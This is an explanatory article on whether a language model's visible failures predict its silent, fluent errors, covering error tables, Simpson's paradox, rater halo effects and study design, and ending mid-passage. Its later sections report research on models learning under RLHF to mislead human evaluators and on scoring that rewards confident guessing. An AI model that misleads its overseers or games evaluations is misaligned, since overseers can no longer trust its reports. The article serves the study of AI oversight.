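# Do a language model's visible failures predict its silent errors?

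## What are visible failures and silent errors?

A language model is a computer program that writes text in reply to a request, using statistical patterns from a very large body of earlier writing. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models, as do many translation services, coding assistants and agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. All of them make mistakes, and some mistakes are much easier to notice than others. Anyone can tell when output is garbled, off the subject or absurd. But when output is clear, orderly and wrong, a reader who does not already know the answer has no reason to suspect a mistake. People who must decide how far to trust a model would like to know whether its visible failures predict its silent errors.

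Suppose someone asks a language model how many 500-milligram tablets of paracetamol a healthy adult may take in a day. The standard limit is eight. The model might reply incoherently, with something like "Adult the tablets daily of of when paracetamol is." It might make an obvious blunder and give the limit as 4,000 tablets, which is the correct number of milligrams. Or it might reply in good English with the correct dose of one or two tablets at a time and the correct gap of at least four hours between doses, but the wrong limit of twelve tablets in 24 hours.

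A *visible failure* is a fault that a reader can recognise from the output alone, such as incoherence, an off-topic reply, a crash or an obvious blunder. The scrambled reply and the 4,000 tablets are both visible failures. A *substantive error* is wrong content, such as a false claim, a wrong result, a changed meaning or a task not done. The 4,000 tablets are also a substantive error, but a reply that gives the correct limit of eight and then repeats the sentence three times is only a visible failure. A *silent error* is a substantive error that a reader can't recognise from the output alone, so finding it takes outside knowledge or a check. A reader could easily check the twelve tablets against the leaflet in the packet, but would have to think of doing so.

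Visible failures are easiest to tell apart from silent errors when software reads the output. In *Parsed, Plausible, Wrong*, Ahmed, Dunaev and colleagues (2026) trained two small models to turn pizza orders in everyday English into a structured form that ordering software can process. The model may produce the correct order, refuse, produce output that the software cannot parse, or produce output that parses but is not what the customer ordered. Refusals and unparseable output are "detectable", because the software can ask the customer again. A well-formed wrong order is "silent" and goes to the kitchen. The same group's companion paper, *Clean Tickets, Wrong Orders* (2026), describes this as "a clean ticket for a wrong order". Ordinary prose has no parser, so readers have to make the distinction themselves, and they do not all make it in the same way.

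### Visibility depends on the observer

*Human vs. artificial intelligence* (Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues, 2025) reports that ChatGPT, answering hospital drug queries, described Actrapid, an insulin, as a painkiller. To a doctor, this is as big a blunder as the 4,000 tablets, but someone who has never heard of the drug sees an ordinary sentence about pain relief.

Even experts can differ in the errors they report, though. Three doctors in that study, with 1, 4 and 23 years of experience, read the same 70 answers from ChatGPT 3.5, a model from 2023. They reported wrong information in 46%, 33% and 56% of the answers respectively, so the share did not rise steadily with experience. They also agreed poorly on which answers were wrong. With three readers and no independent count of the true errors, the study mainly shows that experts' checks can vary widely.

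How well lay readers spot bad advice depends a lot on the question. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) showed 115 people fifteen pieces of chatbot advice on common health problems, five of them inaccurate. Only 11% accepted the bad advice on heartburn as accurate, but 36% accepted the bad advice on headache with disturbed vision, and another 23% had no opinion. Participants also rejected some good advice, including 30% who rejected an accurate answer about a child with a high fever. The researchers, not clinicians, decided which answers were accurate. *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024) reported that lay participants rated low-accuracy AI answers about as highly as doctors' answers. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), five of ten domain experts who assessed answers to scholarly questions raised concerns about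 plausible but incorrect statements that would mislead a non-expert.

Programs that check other programs catch a different set of faults. A compiler, which translates source code into instructions that a machine can run, stops at a single undeclared variable in ten thousand lines. A lay reader wouldn't recognize that fault, and an experienced programmer may miss it. But a compiler can't tell whether valid code does what it was meant to do. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, had a model insert single faults into good answers. It swapped cause and effect, dropped an essential detail, replaced a name or number with a related wrong one, or reversed a logical condition. In one example, the original database command deletes the accounts marked inactive. The altered command lacks that condition and deletes every account, but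 it is still valid, so the database will run it.

The same experiment roughly indicates how many faults a second model notices. When asked to improve the damaged answers with no hint about what was wrong, Gemini 3 Flash repaired 86% of the planted faults and the much smaller Qwen3-8B repaired 43%. Gemini had also planted the faults, which may have helped it, and a model can remove a fault without noticing it while rewriting a passage. Even so, the results show that one automatic reader can catch errors that another misses.

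A translation is fluent if it reads naturally in its own language, and adequate if it keeps the sense of the original. *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation* (Gain, Appicharla and Ekbal, 2026) points out that a perfectly fluent translation can omit content, reverse a relation or change a name, and that such errors may be impossible to find from the translation alone.

In *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether 452 visitors to a language museum in Washington noticed errors in English translations of short Spanish messages. Some translations were clumsy ("a bristle instrument" for a string instrument). Others read smoothly but changed the meaning, such as one that turned stepping on letters and signs into writing them. The 36 visitors with strong Spanish noticed both kinds of error. The 353 with some Spanish noticed the clumsy English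 but not the changed meanings. The 63 with no Spanish noticed neither, although English speakers in a pre-test had picked out the clumsy sentences without help. The group with no Spanish is small, so its result is tentative, but it suggests that people can overlook a visible fault when they feel unqualified to judge.

However, there is good evidence that readers can detect many changes of meaning from the translation alone. In *Context-Aware Monolingual Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Picinini and Castilho (2025) had four professional translators mark errors in English texts that two commercial systems had translated into Brazilian Portuguese, first without the English and a week later with it. The researchers judged that 325 of the 333 reported errors (98%) could be identified from the Portuguese alone. For example, one system translated "wall" in a review of the Great Wall of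 China with three different Portuguese words, and the inconsistency revealed the mistake. These readers were professionals who had the whole document, and the count excludes errors that nobody reported. Errors are most likely to stay silent when the wrong meaning fits the surrounding text as well as the right one would.

A count of silent errors therefore means little without knowing who checked the output and what they could consult. A sensible default observer is an attentive adult with general knowledge and access only to the output. A count based on the errors that a pharmacologist, a compiler or a bilingual reader can detect applies only to that observer.

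### Three things that researchers call visible

Even with the observer fixed, studies of "visible" failure do not all measure the same thing. Some look for faults in the text. Dou, Forbes and colleagues (2021), in *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?*, trained crowd workers to mark problem passages in 1,300 news-style paragraphs, some written by people and some by models of that period. The workers used ten labels, including incoherence, redundancy, self-contradiction, bad arithmetic and breaches of common sense. A reference to "Japanese Prime Minister Justin Trudeau" counted as a factual error because the reader knew it was wrong. Two of the labels, "Needs Google" and "Technical Jargon", mark passages that a reader cannot assess without help, rather than errors. Readers applied these two most often to the paragraphs written by people. A paragraph with no error marks may therefore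 be correct, or it may contain many claims that the readers could not judge.

Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, instead call a failure visible if the user noticed it and reacted, for instance by correcting the model or restating the request. By this definition, even an obvious self-contradiction is invisible if the user doesn't react to it, though Dou's crowd workers would have marked it. Potts and Sudhof report that 79% of the failures in a large log of ChatGPT conversations were invisible in this sense, but some of those failures would be obvious to anyone who read the transcript.

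Users rarely complain explicitly. *UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) identified 199 complaints and 65 uses of the dislike button in 40,000 sessions with a Chinese AI assistant. Users far more often repeated their request (10,337 cases) or reworded it (4,773), which may or may not mean that the answer was bad. When users were unhappy, the most common failure in the resulting test set was long-windedness, not false information. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) reports that dissatisfaction often doesn't show in what users type next. The researchers took ChatGPT dialogues in which users had flagged unsatisfying replies, and tried to identify the messages that followed those replies. Their best methods scored about 33% on a measure where guessing scores 18%.

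Users also complain for reasons other than bad answers. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) considers poorly written prompts and refusals by the model. In the real conversations that Don-Yehiya and colleagues examined, an automatic filter judged that only 48% of the negative feedback would apply to every user with the same question. The rest depended on the user's taste or circumstances, as when someone asked for a pasta recipe and turned out to want a vegan one. But a complaint can also reveal an error that the text alone doesn't show, because the user knows something the text leaves out. Given the user's feedback, Qwen3-8B resolved 53% of the problems in those conversations, compared with 26% without it, though human checkers agreed only weakly with the automatic scoring.

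The last sense of "visible" is disagreement between repeated answers. If someone asks the same model the paracetamol question ten times, it might answer "eight" seven times and "twelve" three times. No single reply looks wrong and no user has complained, so only comparing the replies reveals the disagreement. If the model answers "twelve" all ten times, the comparison reveals nothing.

A finding about one of these signals does not necessarily apply to the others. An editor cannot learn what a clumsy paragraph indicates from a study of complaints, and a test that compares repeated answers may find errors in text with no surface faults.

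### Sampling, scale and training on human feedback

Repeated answers differ because of *sampling*. A model builds its reply out of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score *z* for every possible next token, converts the scores into probabilities, and draws one token at random using them. A setting called temperature, *T*, controls how even the probabilities are, with each token's probability proportional to exp(*z*/*T*). Suppose that at a temperature of 1 the model gives "eight" a probability of 0.7 and "twelve" 0.3. Halving the temperature squares the odds between them, so the probability of "twelve" falls to about 0.16. At a temperature of zero the model always takes the most likely token, so it would answer "eight" every time, or "twelve" every time if the probabilities were reversed. (In practice, answers from commercial services still vary a little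 at zero, as Potts and Sudhof note.) Another common setting, top-*p*, limits the draw to the smallest set of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*.

These settings change how a text looks without changing what the model has learned. Dou and colleagues found that when GPT-3 always chose the most likely token, its text had more marked errors than text from a model less than a hundredth of its size. When they also penalized tokens that had already appeared, GPT-3 produced about as few marked errors as human writers did, without any retraining.

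*Scale* is the size of a model and of its training. Model size is usually given as the number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. The models in Dou's comparison ranged from 117 million to 175 billion parameters. Larger models trained with more data and computing power generally perform better across many tasks, but capability also depends on the quality of the data and the training methods, which can improve a model at a given size.

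*Training on human feedback* usually comes after a model has learned to predict text. People compare replies to the same request and choose the one they prefer. Developers use those choices to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which replies people will like, then adjust the language model so that its replies score higher. The method rewards whatever the raters notice. A rater who does not know the limit for paracetamol may well prefer the tidy reply with the twelve to a clumsy one with the eight.

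### The overseer's question

An overseer is anyone who answers for a model's output, such as a pharmacist whose hospital uses a chatbot or an engineer who approves code that an agent wrote. Overseers can count visible failures with almost no effort. Silent errors take much more work to count, because finding each one requires a check against the source text, the drug leaflet or the running system. An overseer who has read a few hundred outputs and seen very few visible failures wants to know whether the rest can be trusted. If visible failures and silent errors rise and fall together, the overseer can use the count of visible failures instead of counting silent errors.

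Ahmed and colleagues trained the same model on the same pizza-ordering task with different notations for its output, and two of the notations were almost equally accurate. With nested brackets, the model got 85.8% of orders right. The software or the customer would have seen a failure in 3.9% of cases, and 10.3% went through wrong. With plain words, 87.5% were right, 8.0% failed visibly and 4.5% went through wrong. The *hidden share*, meaning the fraction of all substantive errors that are silent, was about 73% with brackets and 36% with words, if a refused or unreadable order counts as a task not done. An overseer who chose between the two notations by counting visible failures would have chosen brackets and let through more than twice as many wrong orders. This is a small model on a narrow task, and the comparison is between two set-ups, so it does not show whether a clumsy answer from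 a given model is more likely to be wrong than a smooth one.

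## How can one test whether visible failures predict silent errors?

To test whether visibly faulty answers are wrong more often than clean ones, a researcher has to judge each output twice, once for visible failures and once for substantive errors. Each output is then visibly faulty and wrong, visibly faulty but right, clean but wrong, or clean and right. Counting the outputs in each group gives a two-by-two table, from which all the usual measures of association can be calculated.

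### The two-by-two table

Popović (2020), in *Relations between comprehensibility and adequacy errors in machine translation output*, gives enough counts to fill such a table. The material was 222 English film and product reviews, which online services from Google, Microsoft and Amazon had translated into Croatian and Serbian. Researchers and students of computational linguistics, all native speakers of the target language, first read the translations alone and marked any words they could not understand. About two weeks later they compared the same translations with the English and marked the words whose meaning had changed. They graded each problem as major or minor. The counts for major problems, word by word, are:

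| | Serious meaning error | No serious meaning error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seriously incomprehensible | *a* = 885 | *b* = 1,002 | 1,887 |
| Not seriously incomprehensible | *c* = 1,078 | *d* = 16,872 | 17,950 |
| Total | 1,963 | 17,874 | 19,837 |

Popović reports the totals and the overlap between the two kinds of problem. The precision, lift and phi below are calculations from those counts and do not appear in the paper.

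*Precision* is the share of visible failures that are also substantive errors, *a*/(*a* + *b*). Here it is 885 out of 1,887, or 47%. *Recall* is the share of substantive errors that are also visible, *a*/(*a* + *c*), or 45%. The *hidden share* is the remaining 55%, *c*/(*a* + *c*). *Lift* is precision divided by the error rate among words with no serious visible fault, *c*/(*c* + *d*). That rate is 6.0%, so the lift is about 7.8. Epidemiologists call this ratio relative risk.

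The *phi coefficient* puts all four cells into one number:

phi = (*ad* − *bc*) / √[(*a* + *b*)(*c* + *d*)(*a* + *c*)(*b* + *d*)]

The top line sets the words on which the two judgements agree against those on which they differ, and the bottom line keeps the result between −1 and 1. Popović's counts give a phi of about 0.40. If the two kinds of fault had nothing to do with each other, about 187 words would have had both by chance, not 885. (Phi also shifts with how common each fault is, so values from different datasets are hard to compare.)

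Using serious visible faults as a warning would miss more than half of the serious meaning errors, even though those errors were nearly eight times as common in incomprehensible words (47%) as in words without a serious visible fault (6%). The words without such a fault outnumbered the incomprehensible ones by more than nine to one (17,950 to 1,887), so their lower error rate still produced more errors.

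The gap can be much wider. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers. Ten are gibberish and wrong, and 190 of the 990 readable answers are also wrong. Precision is 100% and the lift is above five, but throwing out the gibberish would remove ten errors and leave 190, a hidden share of 95%. Precision can also be high simply because of how errors are defined. In the pizza-ordering experiment by Ahmed and colleagues, every unreadable order was an error by definition.

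The hidden share depends heavily on how bad a fault must be to count as visible. Of the 1,078 serious meaning errors in the bottom row, 490 were in words that readers had marked as a minor problem (slightly awkward but understandable). Counting those minor marks as visible failures lowers the hidden share from 55% to 30%. It also lowers precision from 47% to 30%, because readers marked many correct words as slightly awkward too. The lift stays at 7.8. An overseer who reacted to every awkward word would catch more errors but spend much more time checking correct words.

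Some of Popović's examples show why readers missed the remaining 30%. In a film review, "the mummy's ghost" became "the mother's ghost", which is correct Croatian and plausible in a film. By contrast, "Best readily available food coloring" became something like "best easy coloring of food", and readers marked part of it as both incomprehensible and wrong. Missing words were especially hard to notice. Of the places where readers marked an omission, they marked 71.5% only after seeing the English and 9.3% both before and after. They marked the other 19.2% only before seeing the English, and nothing was actually missing there.

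These word counts provide less evidence than their size suggests, because neighbouring words are not independent. When one bad word made a whole sentence incomprehensible, readers also marked the correct words around it. According to Popović, this effect accounts for a third of the 660 words that were marked incomprehensible but were entirely correct. It lowers precision and means the 19,837 words amount to far fewer separate observations, perhaps closer to the 1,500 sentences or even the 222 reviews.

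The labels are noisy too. Readers agreed on more than 70% of words, which Popović considers high, but two readers marking words at random, at the rates in this study, would agree on roughly 62% because most words have no mark. Random labelling mistakes usually pull phi towards zero, so the true association could be stronger than 0.40.

### Visible errors and errors elsewhere

Popović's table treats each word separately, so it shows how often a serious error is itself visible. It doesn't show whether a visible fault in one place is a sign of silent errors elsewhere, which an overseer often wants to know. For example, anyone can see that 4,000 tablets of paracetamol is wrong, but the overseer wants to know whether that mistake makes it more likely that the next sentence gives the wrong gap between doses, or that the same model is wrong about ibuprofen.

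One of these questions can have a strong result while the other has none. Suppose a translation service garbles idioms and also confuses similar names. Each garbled idiom is a visible error, so a word-by-word table will have a high lift. But if idioms and names appear in different reviews, a reader who finds a garbled idiom learns nothing about the names.

Testing whether visible failures predict silent errors elsewhere requires a larger unit, such as a sentence, an answer, a session or a whole model. The rows of the table then separate units with a visible failure from those without one, and the columns separate units with at least one silent error from those with none. The error column must exclude visible errors, because otherwise a visible error would count as predicting itself.

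Popović released the annotated text, so anyone could build this second table from it. Sentences, at about 13 words each, would be better units than whole reviews. The average review has 89 words, of which eight or nine are seriously incomprehensible and about five have serious meaning errors but are more or less understandable. Most reviews probably have some of each, which leaves few clean reviews for comparison. Long sentences have more room for both kinds of fault, so the test should compare sentences of similar length.

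### The level of comparison can reverse the answer

*Simpson's Paradox and the Accuracy-Fluency Tradeoff in Translation* (Lim, Vylomova and colleagues, 2024) shows that the result of such a test can depend heavily on what the researcher compares. The study used translations in which annotators had marked every error. Each translation starts with 25 points for accuracy and 25 for fluency, and generally loses five points for a major error and one for a minor error. The largest dataset has 11,219 source passages, mostly single sentences, from an annual translation competition, with about ten different translations of each.

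Across the whole dataset, accuracy and fluency had a correlation of 0.39, so accurate translations tended to be fluent. But among translations of the same sentence, most of the correlations were negative, so the more accurate translations tended to be less fluent.

One of the sentences was "I issued you a refund of the book." A German translation with *gab* ("gave") got full marks for fluency but lost two points for accuracy, because "gave" doesn't mean quite the same thing as "issued." Another translation used *stellte … aus* ("issued"), which was fully accurate but cost it two points for fluency because that past tense sounds too formal.

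This is an instance of Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship in pooled data disappears or reverses within the groups that make up the pool. An invented example with 2,000 answers from a language model shows how it can happen:

| Questions | Clumsy answers that are wrong | Smooth answers that are wrong | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 5 of 100 (5%) | 90 of 900 (10%) | 0.5 |
| Hard | 450 of 900 (50%) | 60 of 100 (60%) | 0.83 |
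| All | 455 of 1,000 (46%) | 150 of 1,000 (15%) | 3.0 |

Clumsy answers are wrong less often than smooth ones on both easy and hard questions. But hard questions produce most of the clumsy answers and most of the errors, so in the pooled data clumsy answers are wrong three times as often as smooth ones. The Mantel–Haenszel ratio, a standard tool in epidemiology, compares answers within each group and then combines the results. It gives a lift of 0.79 here.

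Which figure to use depends on the decision. If someone has a set of answers and doesn't know which questions were hard, they should use the pooled figure, because a clumsy answer in that set is three times as likely to be wrong. Someone choosing between two answers to the same question should use the separate figures for easy and hard questions, and would do slightly better to pick the clumsy answer. Lim and colleagues argue for comparing translations of the same sentence because a translator has to choose between possible versions of it.

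Lim and colleagues explain the negative correlation between accuracy and fluency with Bayes' rule. For a source sentence *x* and a translation *y*, the probability *p*(*y*|*x*) is proportional to *p*(*x*|*y*) × *p*(*y*). The factor *p*(*x*|*y*) represents accuracy, because it is high if the source is easy to recover from the translation. The factor *p*(*y*) represents fluency, because it is high if the translation is natural in its own language. Good translators and good systems only offer candidates for which the product is high. If the product is about the same for every candidate, one with higher accuracy must have lower fluency. The correlation therefore doesn't mean that good style causes mistakes.

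In the researchers' simulations, the tradeoff was stronger among the best tenth of candidates than among all of them. The negative correlation may therefore not apply to a model that sometimes answers incoherently. If some of its answers to a question are incoherent and wrong while the others are readable and right, the correlation for that question will be positive.

There are other reasons for caution. A translation that annotators classed as no translation at all received zero for both accuracy and fluency, which by itself raises the pooled correlation. In a second dataset, of translations by learners, the pooled correlation was −0.085. The researchers suggest that too many translations had full marks for differences to show. The accuracy score also counts every change of meaning, including those a reader could notice, so the study covers substantive errors in general rather than silent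 ones specifically.

At the level of whole systems, the relationship is again positive but far from perfect. In *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?*, Shayegh, Peter and colleagues (2025) compared pairs of translation systems from the same competition in 2023 and 2024. The more accurate system was also the more fluent one in 67% to 74% of system pairs, depending on the language pair and year, compared with 50% expected by chance. Someone who chose the more fluent of two systems would therefore get the less accurate one about three times in ten.

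The result also depends on which systems are compared. Among the real systems, ranking by fluency agreed with ranking by overall quality on 76% of pairs. When Shayegh and colleagues built artificial systems that differed mainly in accuracy, agreement fell to 53%.

Even for a single system, the correlation between visible failures and silent errors can change sign during development. *You Cannot Feed Two Birds with One Score* (2025) reports that tuning a system towards a measure of accuracy makes its translations more natural at first, but much less natural if developers tune it too far. The paper recommends reporting accuracy and naturalness separately, since a single score hides such changes.

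### The halo effect

All of these numbers are reliable only if the people who label visible failures and the people who label errors are judging different things, and often they are not. In the *halo effect*, a rater's general impression influences ratings that should be separate. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) notes that the psychologist Edward Thorndike documented the effect in 1920. When a checker distrusts clumsy text and reports an error that isn't there, the output moves from cell *b* to cell *a* of the two-by-two table, so the lift and phi come out too high.

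In *(Meta-) Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Callison-Burch, Fordyce and colleagues, 2007), judges scored each translation from 1 to 5 for fluency and, separately, for how much of the meaning it kept. The scores were so highly correlated that the researchers thought the distinction between fluency and meaning "might be false", and that people "have a hard time separating" the two.

A high correlation doesn't prove a halo, though. A translation too garbled to read conveys little meaning whoever judges it, and an easy sentence is likely to come out both fluent and accurate. Sunkavalli (2026) similarly points out in *LLM Judges as Raters* that marks for different aspects of student essays correlate largely because students who are good at one aspect of writing tend to be good at the others.

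Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, found a better way to detect a halo. They asked crowd workers to check language models' answers for ten kinds of error, including irrelevance, false claims and self-contradiction. Some of the answers had been written for a different request. The workers correctly marked these down for relevance, but they also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in them, even though the instructions said that a correct but irrelevant answer should pass on factuality. Pairing an answer with the wrong request doesn't add false claims or contradictions to it, so the extra errors existed only in the labels.

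The same study shows that a poor choice of labeller can reverse the result. The researchers told models to answer assertively or hesitantly, without showing the workers those instructions. Excluding refusals, the workers found factual errors in 2.2% of the assertive answers and 7.1% of the hesitant ones. The researchers then checked a sample carefully and found errors in 24.6% of the assertive answers and 12.5% of the hesitant ones. Their sample had only 300 answers across five styles, so their figures rest on few errors, and they were not blind to the hypothesis. Still, the workers clearly missed most of the false claims. When models had no special instructions, the workers found errors in 4.3% of answers, and the researchers found them in 20.3%.

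*ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* (2024) connects this to an older finding in psychology that people tend to believe text that is easy to read. A halo can also work in the other direction. *Have Your Text and Use It Too!* (2020), which asked crowd workers to rate only how fluent texts were, gives the example of an airport that "has a runway length of Shehbaz Sharif". The phrase is grammatical, but a rater may well mark it down for fluency because it makes no sense.

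Using language models as judges does not remove the problem. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compared a model's verdicts on medical conversations when it judged each criterion separately and when it judged all of them together. With Qwen3-32B, the two methods gave identical verdicts on every criterion in only 36% of conversations. Random variation can't explain this, because repeated runs of the same judgement agreed at least 98% of the time.

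Separate judgements reduce the halo effect. Sunkavalli had language models mark Portuguese exam essays on five aspects of writing, and measured the correlation that remained between marks after allowing for each essay's overall quality and each judge's strictness. When the models marked each aspect in a separate call, the median correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16. It is still unclear whether language models show more of a halo than trained human raters, because the measure is not very stable. The same human raters scored between 0.00 and 0.26 in one analysis and between 0.36 and 0.59 in another.

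### Designing a good test

A good test therefore collects the two kinds of label separately. The people who label visible failures should see only the output, as Popović's readers did in their first round, and ideally different people should check the content later. Popović's readers did both, and the two weeks between rounds may not have been long enough for them to forget which passages had annoyed them. They also knew English, and a bilingual reader can sometimes guess the English phrase behind a clumsy translation. Popović suggests using readers who don't know the source language. Hosking and colleagues assigned different tasks to separate groups and let each person join only one. This was a sensible precaution because workers who had just checked answers for errors gave overall scores that followed those errors more closely than other workers' scores did.

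Clear instructions also help, though they are not enough alone. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) tells its automatic fluency judge to ignore false claims and off-topic content but to penalize corrupted markup and stray symbols. A study of visible failures would also need a question about relevance to catch off-topic replies.

The people who check for substantive errors are harder to blind, because they usually have to read the text. If the task has a short final answer, such as a number, they need to see only that. For longer text, someone else could restate each claim in plain words before the check, although that person might accidentally correct an error.

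Researchers can also plant faults to test the labelling. Adding a few clumsy sentences to correct answers will show how often checkers report errors that aren't there. Adding false claims to fluent answers, as Don-Yehiya and colleagues did, will show how many errors the checkers miss. Missed errors are more likely to be silent ones, which are then counted in cell *d* instead of cell *c*. If Popović's readers had overlooked 400 silent errors, the true lift would be 5.7, not 7.8, and the true hidden share would be 63%, not 55%.

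A researcher can hold difficulty fixed by sampling several answers to the same question. Su, Healey and colleagues (2025), in *Between Underthinking and Overthinking*, did this to study answer length, and the same design would work for visible failures. They took ten answers to each of a large set of maths questions from two small models. Across questions in the MATH benchmark, longer answers went with lower accuracy, with correlations of −0.68 and −0.72. But among the ten answers to a single question, accuracy rose with length at first and then fell in three of the four combinations of model and benchmark. Much of the correlation across questions probably arises because hard questions lead to both longer answers and more mistakes.

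For visible failures, the equivalent would be to compare the clumsy and smooth answers to each question and then combine the results across questions. Questions that the model always gets right or always gets wrong add nothing to this comparison. The questions it always gets wrong may contain many silent errors, so researchers should also report the pooled table.

Ten answers to the same question are not independent, so researchers should calculate margins of error by resampling whole questions, as Sunkavalli did with whole essays. Visible failures may also be too rare to study in a random sample. Hosking and colleagues found grammar or spelling problems in about 1% of answers and dropped that category from their later experiments. Researchers can collect extra outputs with visible failures. This leaves precision and lift unchanged on average, but it distorts phi and makes the hidden share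 look too small, so they must weight the outputs back to their natural frequencies before calculating those two measures.

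## Why might the two kinds of failure go together, and why might they separate?

If visible failures and silent errors tend to occur in the same answers, they most likely share a cause, rather than one causing the other. A hard question, an unfamiliar subject or a very long document can leave a model without the information it needs, and its answer may then ramble in one paragraph and state a plausible falsehood in the next. An overseer who notices the rambling has reason to check the rest of the answer, because the question was probably hard for the model.

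### A common cause

In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) wrote 95 questions that each had no more than 15 correct answers, such as naming the colours of the Olympic rings. They asked language models for 25 answers to each question, so that every model would run out of correct ones. They marked each answer as correct, false or a repetition of an earlier one.

Pythia-12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters, usually listed correct answers first, then false ones, and then began to repeat itself. The other models and datasets in the study showed the same pattern. Repetition is a visible failure, and many of the false items would be silent errors for a reader who didn't know the subject. So when a list ends in repetition, the reader has good reason to doubt the items just before it, even if they look no different from the correct ones.

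Unfamiliar subjects had a similar effect. When the researchers asked for manga by Haru Tanemura, an artist they had made up, the Pythia models gave false titles and repetitions instead of declining to answer. Long answers deteriorated too. In typical Wikipedia text, 70% to 80% of the tokens are distinct, but in biographies by the weaker models the share fell below half after about 150 tokens. Current chatbots rarely get stuck in such loops, so an overseer today would have to rely on milder signs of the same problem.

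When difficulty causes both kinds of failure, visible failures help an overseer predict silent errors only across questions that vary in difficulty. Among answers to a single question, the association may vanish or reverse, as it did in Lim and colleagues' translations. Fixing the visible failure also won't fix the silent one. An editor who tidies a rambling answer leaves any false claim in place and removes the sign that might have led someone to check it.

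### Fluency is easier to learn than facts

A model can learn spelling and grammar from patterns that recur throughout its training text, but many facts follow no pattern. Knowing a thousand people's birthdays doesn't help anyone work out the next person's, so a model can only learn a birthday from text that states it. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates, all neatly formatted.

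The paper also proves a lower limit on such errors. Imagine a test in which half of the statements are valid and half are randomly chosen errors. The language model sorts them, accepting every statement to which it assigns more than a certain probability. Then:

error rate when writing ≥ 2 × (error rate when sorting) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of possible errors. It is tiny for birthdays, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities depart from the training text, and it is usually small after *pretraining*, the stage at which a model learns to predict text. Correct spellings are easy to tell from misspellings, so the limit can be close to zero for spelling. For birthdays that never appeared in the training text, a model can only guess which dates are right, so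 it will make many errors if it answers anyway. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a newly pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

Studies of models during training partly support the idea that models learn facts later than they learn to write fluently. *Probing Across Time* (2021), which followed the early language model RoBERTa, found that linguistic knowledge was generally easy to learn, while other kinds of knowledge took more text and training. According to *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024), a model learns a fact gradually, learning a little more each time the fact appears and forgetting some in between. *LMEnt* (2025) reports that its model learned and forgot facts throughout training, with the highest percentage learned in the last 20,000 steps.

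But models learn some facts early in pretraining. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that accuracy on one set of facts in Arabic, Greek and Korean passed 60% within the first 20,000 steps, then rose slowly or not at all. Models are probably most likely to keep missing facts that their training text seldom repeats, although *LMEnt* found that frequency alone doesn't determine what a model learns.

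More training also helps less with facts that follow no pattern. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tested 17 models on programming requests they should have refused. When the request was theoretically impossible, models with up to 7 billion parameters made something up 84% of the time, compared with 32% for models with at least 80 billion. When the request named a plausible but nonexistent software package, the largest models still made something up 85% of the time. A model can recognise a well-known impossibility from general principles, but it can't tell from a package's name whether the package exists.

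Scoring can widen the gap between fluency and accuracy. Kalai and colleagues point out that most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a one-in-ten chance of being right will therefore score better by guessing. A refusal is a detectable failure, as in the pizza-ordering experiment, so developers who train a model to do well on these benchmarks may be replacing detectable failures with fluent guesses.

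### Text too garbled to be wrong

Severe incoherence can *mask* silent errors, because a reply can't be false unless it makes a claim. The scrambled answer about paracetamol fails the task, but it gives no limit, so it can't leave anyone believing a wrong one. If the same model could write a proper sentence but still didn't know the limit, it might well have given a wrong one, such as twelve tablets.

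Masking weakens the correlation and can even make it negative. When a model often produces gibberish, most of its false claims are in the answers that a reader can follow, so its worst-looking answers contain few silent errors. Readers in Dou and colleagues' study saw signs of this in text from GPT-2, an early model. If a model improves just enough to write readable sentences, its silent errors may rise even as its visible failures fall.

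Ivgi and colleagues found such an exchange when they let models choose how many items to list. Between smaller and larger Pythia models, repetitions fell from 16.4 to 9.7, while false items rose from 2.9 to 6.2. Raising the temperature of Pythia-12B also produced fewer repetitions and more false items, as well as fewer correct ones. (The method of counting guarantees some of this, because an item that repeats an earlier one can't also count as a new falsehood.)

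A common cause and masking can both affect the same data, so the result can depend on whether researchers count errors per answer or per claim. Suppose a garbled answer makes two clear claims, one of them false, while a smooth answer makes ten, three of them false. The smooth answer contains more errors, but a larger share of the garbled answer's claims are false (50% against 30%). Researchers who count errors per answer should therefore also count them per claim.

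### Training removes the faults that judges notice

Training on human feedback, usually by *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), rewards only what raters notice. If they notice contradictions but miss invented statistics, training will tend to remove the contradictions and keep the statistics. The overseer then loses a warning sign even though the answers are no more accurate.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) looked for this effect in two tasks, using models with 7 billion parameters. In the first, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, most of them teachers, writers, editors or college students, could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second, a model wrote a program, and ten students with Python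 experience had ten minutes to judge it and could run it on their own tests. The evaluators judged outputs from before and after RLHF on 250 questions per task, without knowing which were which. They were paid more for correct judgements.

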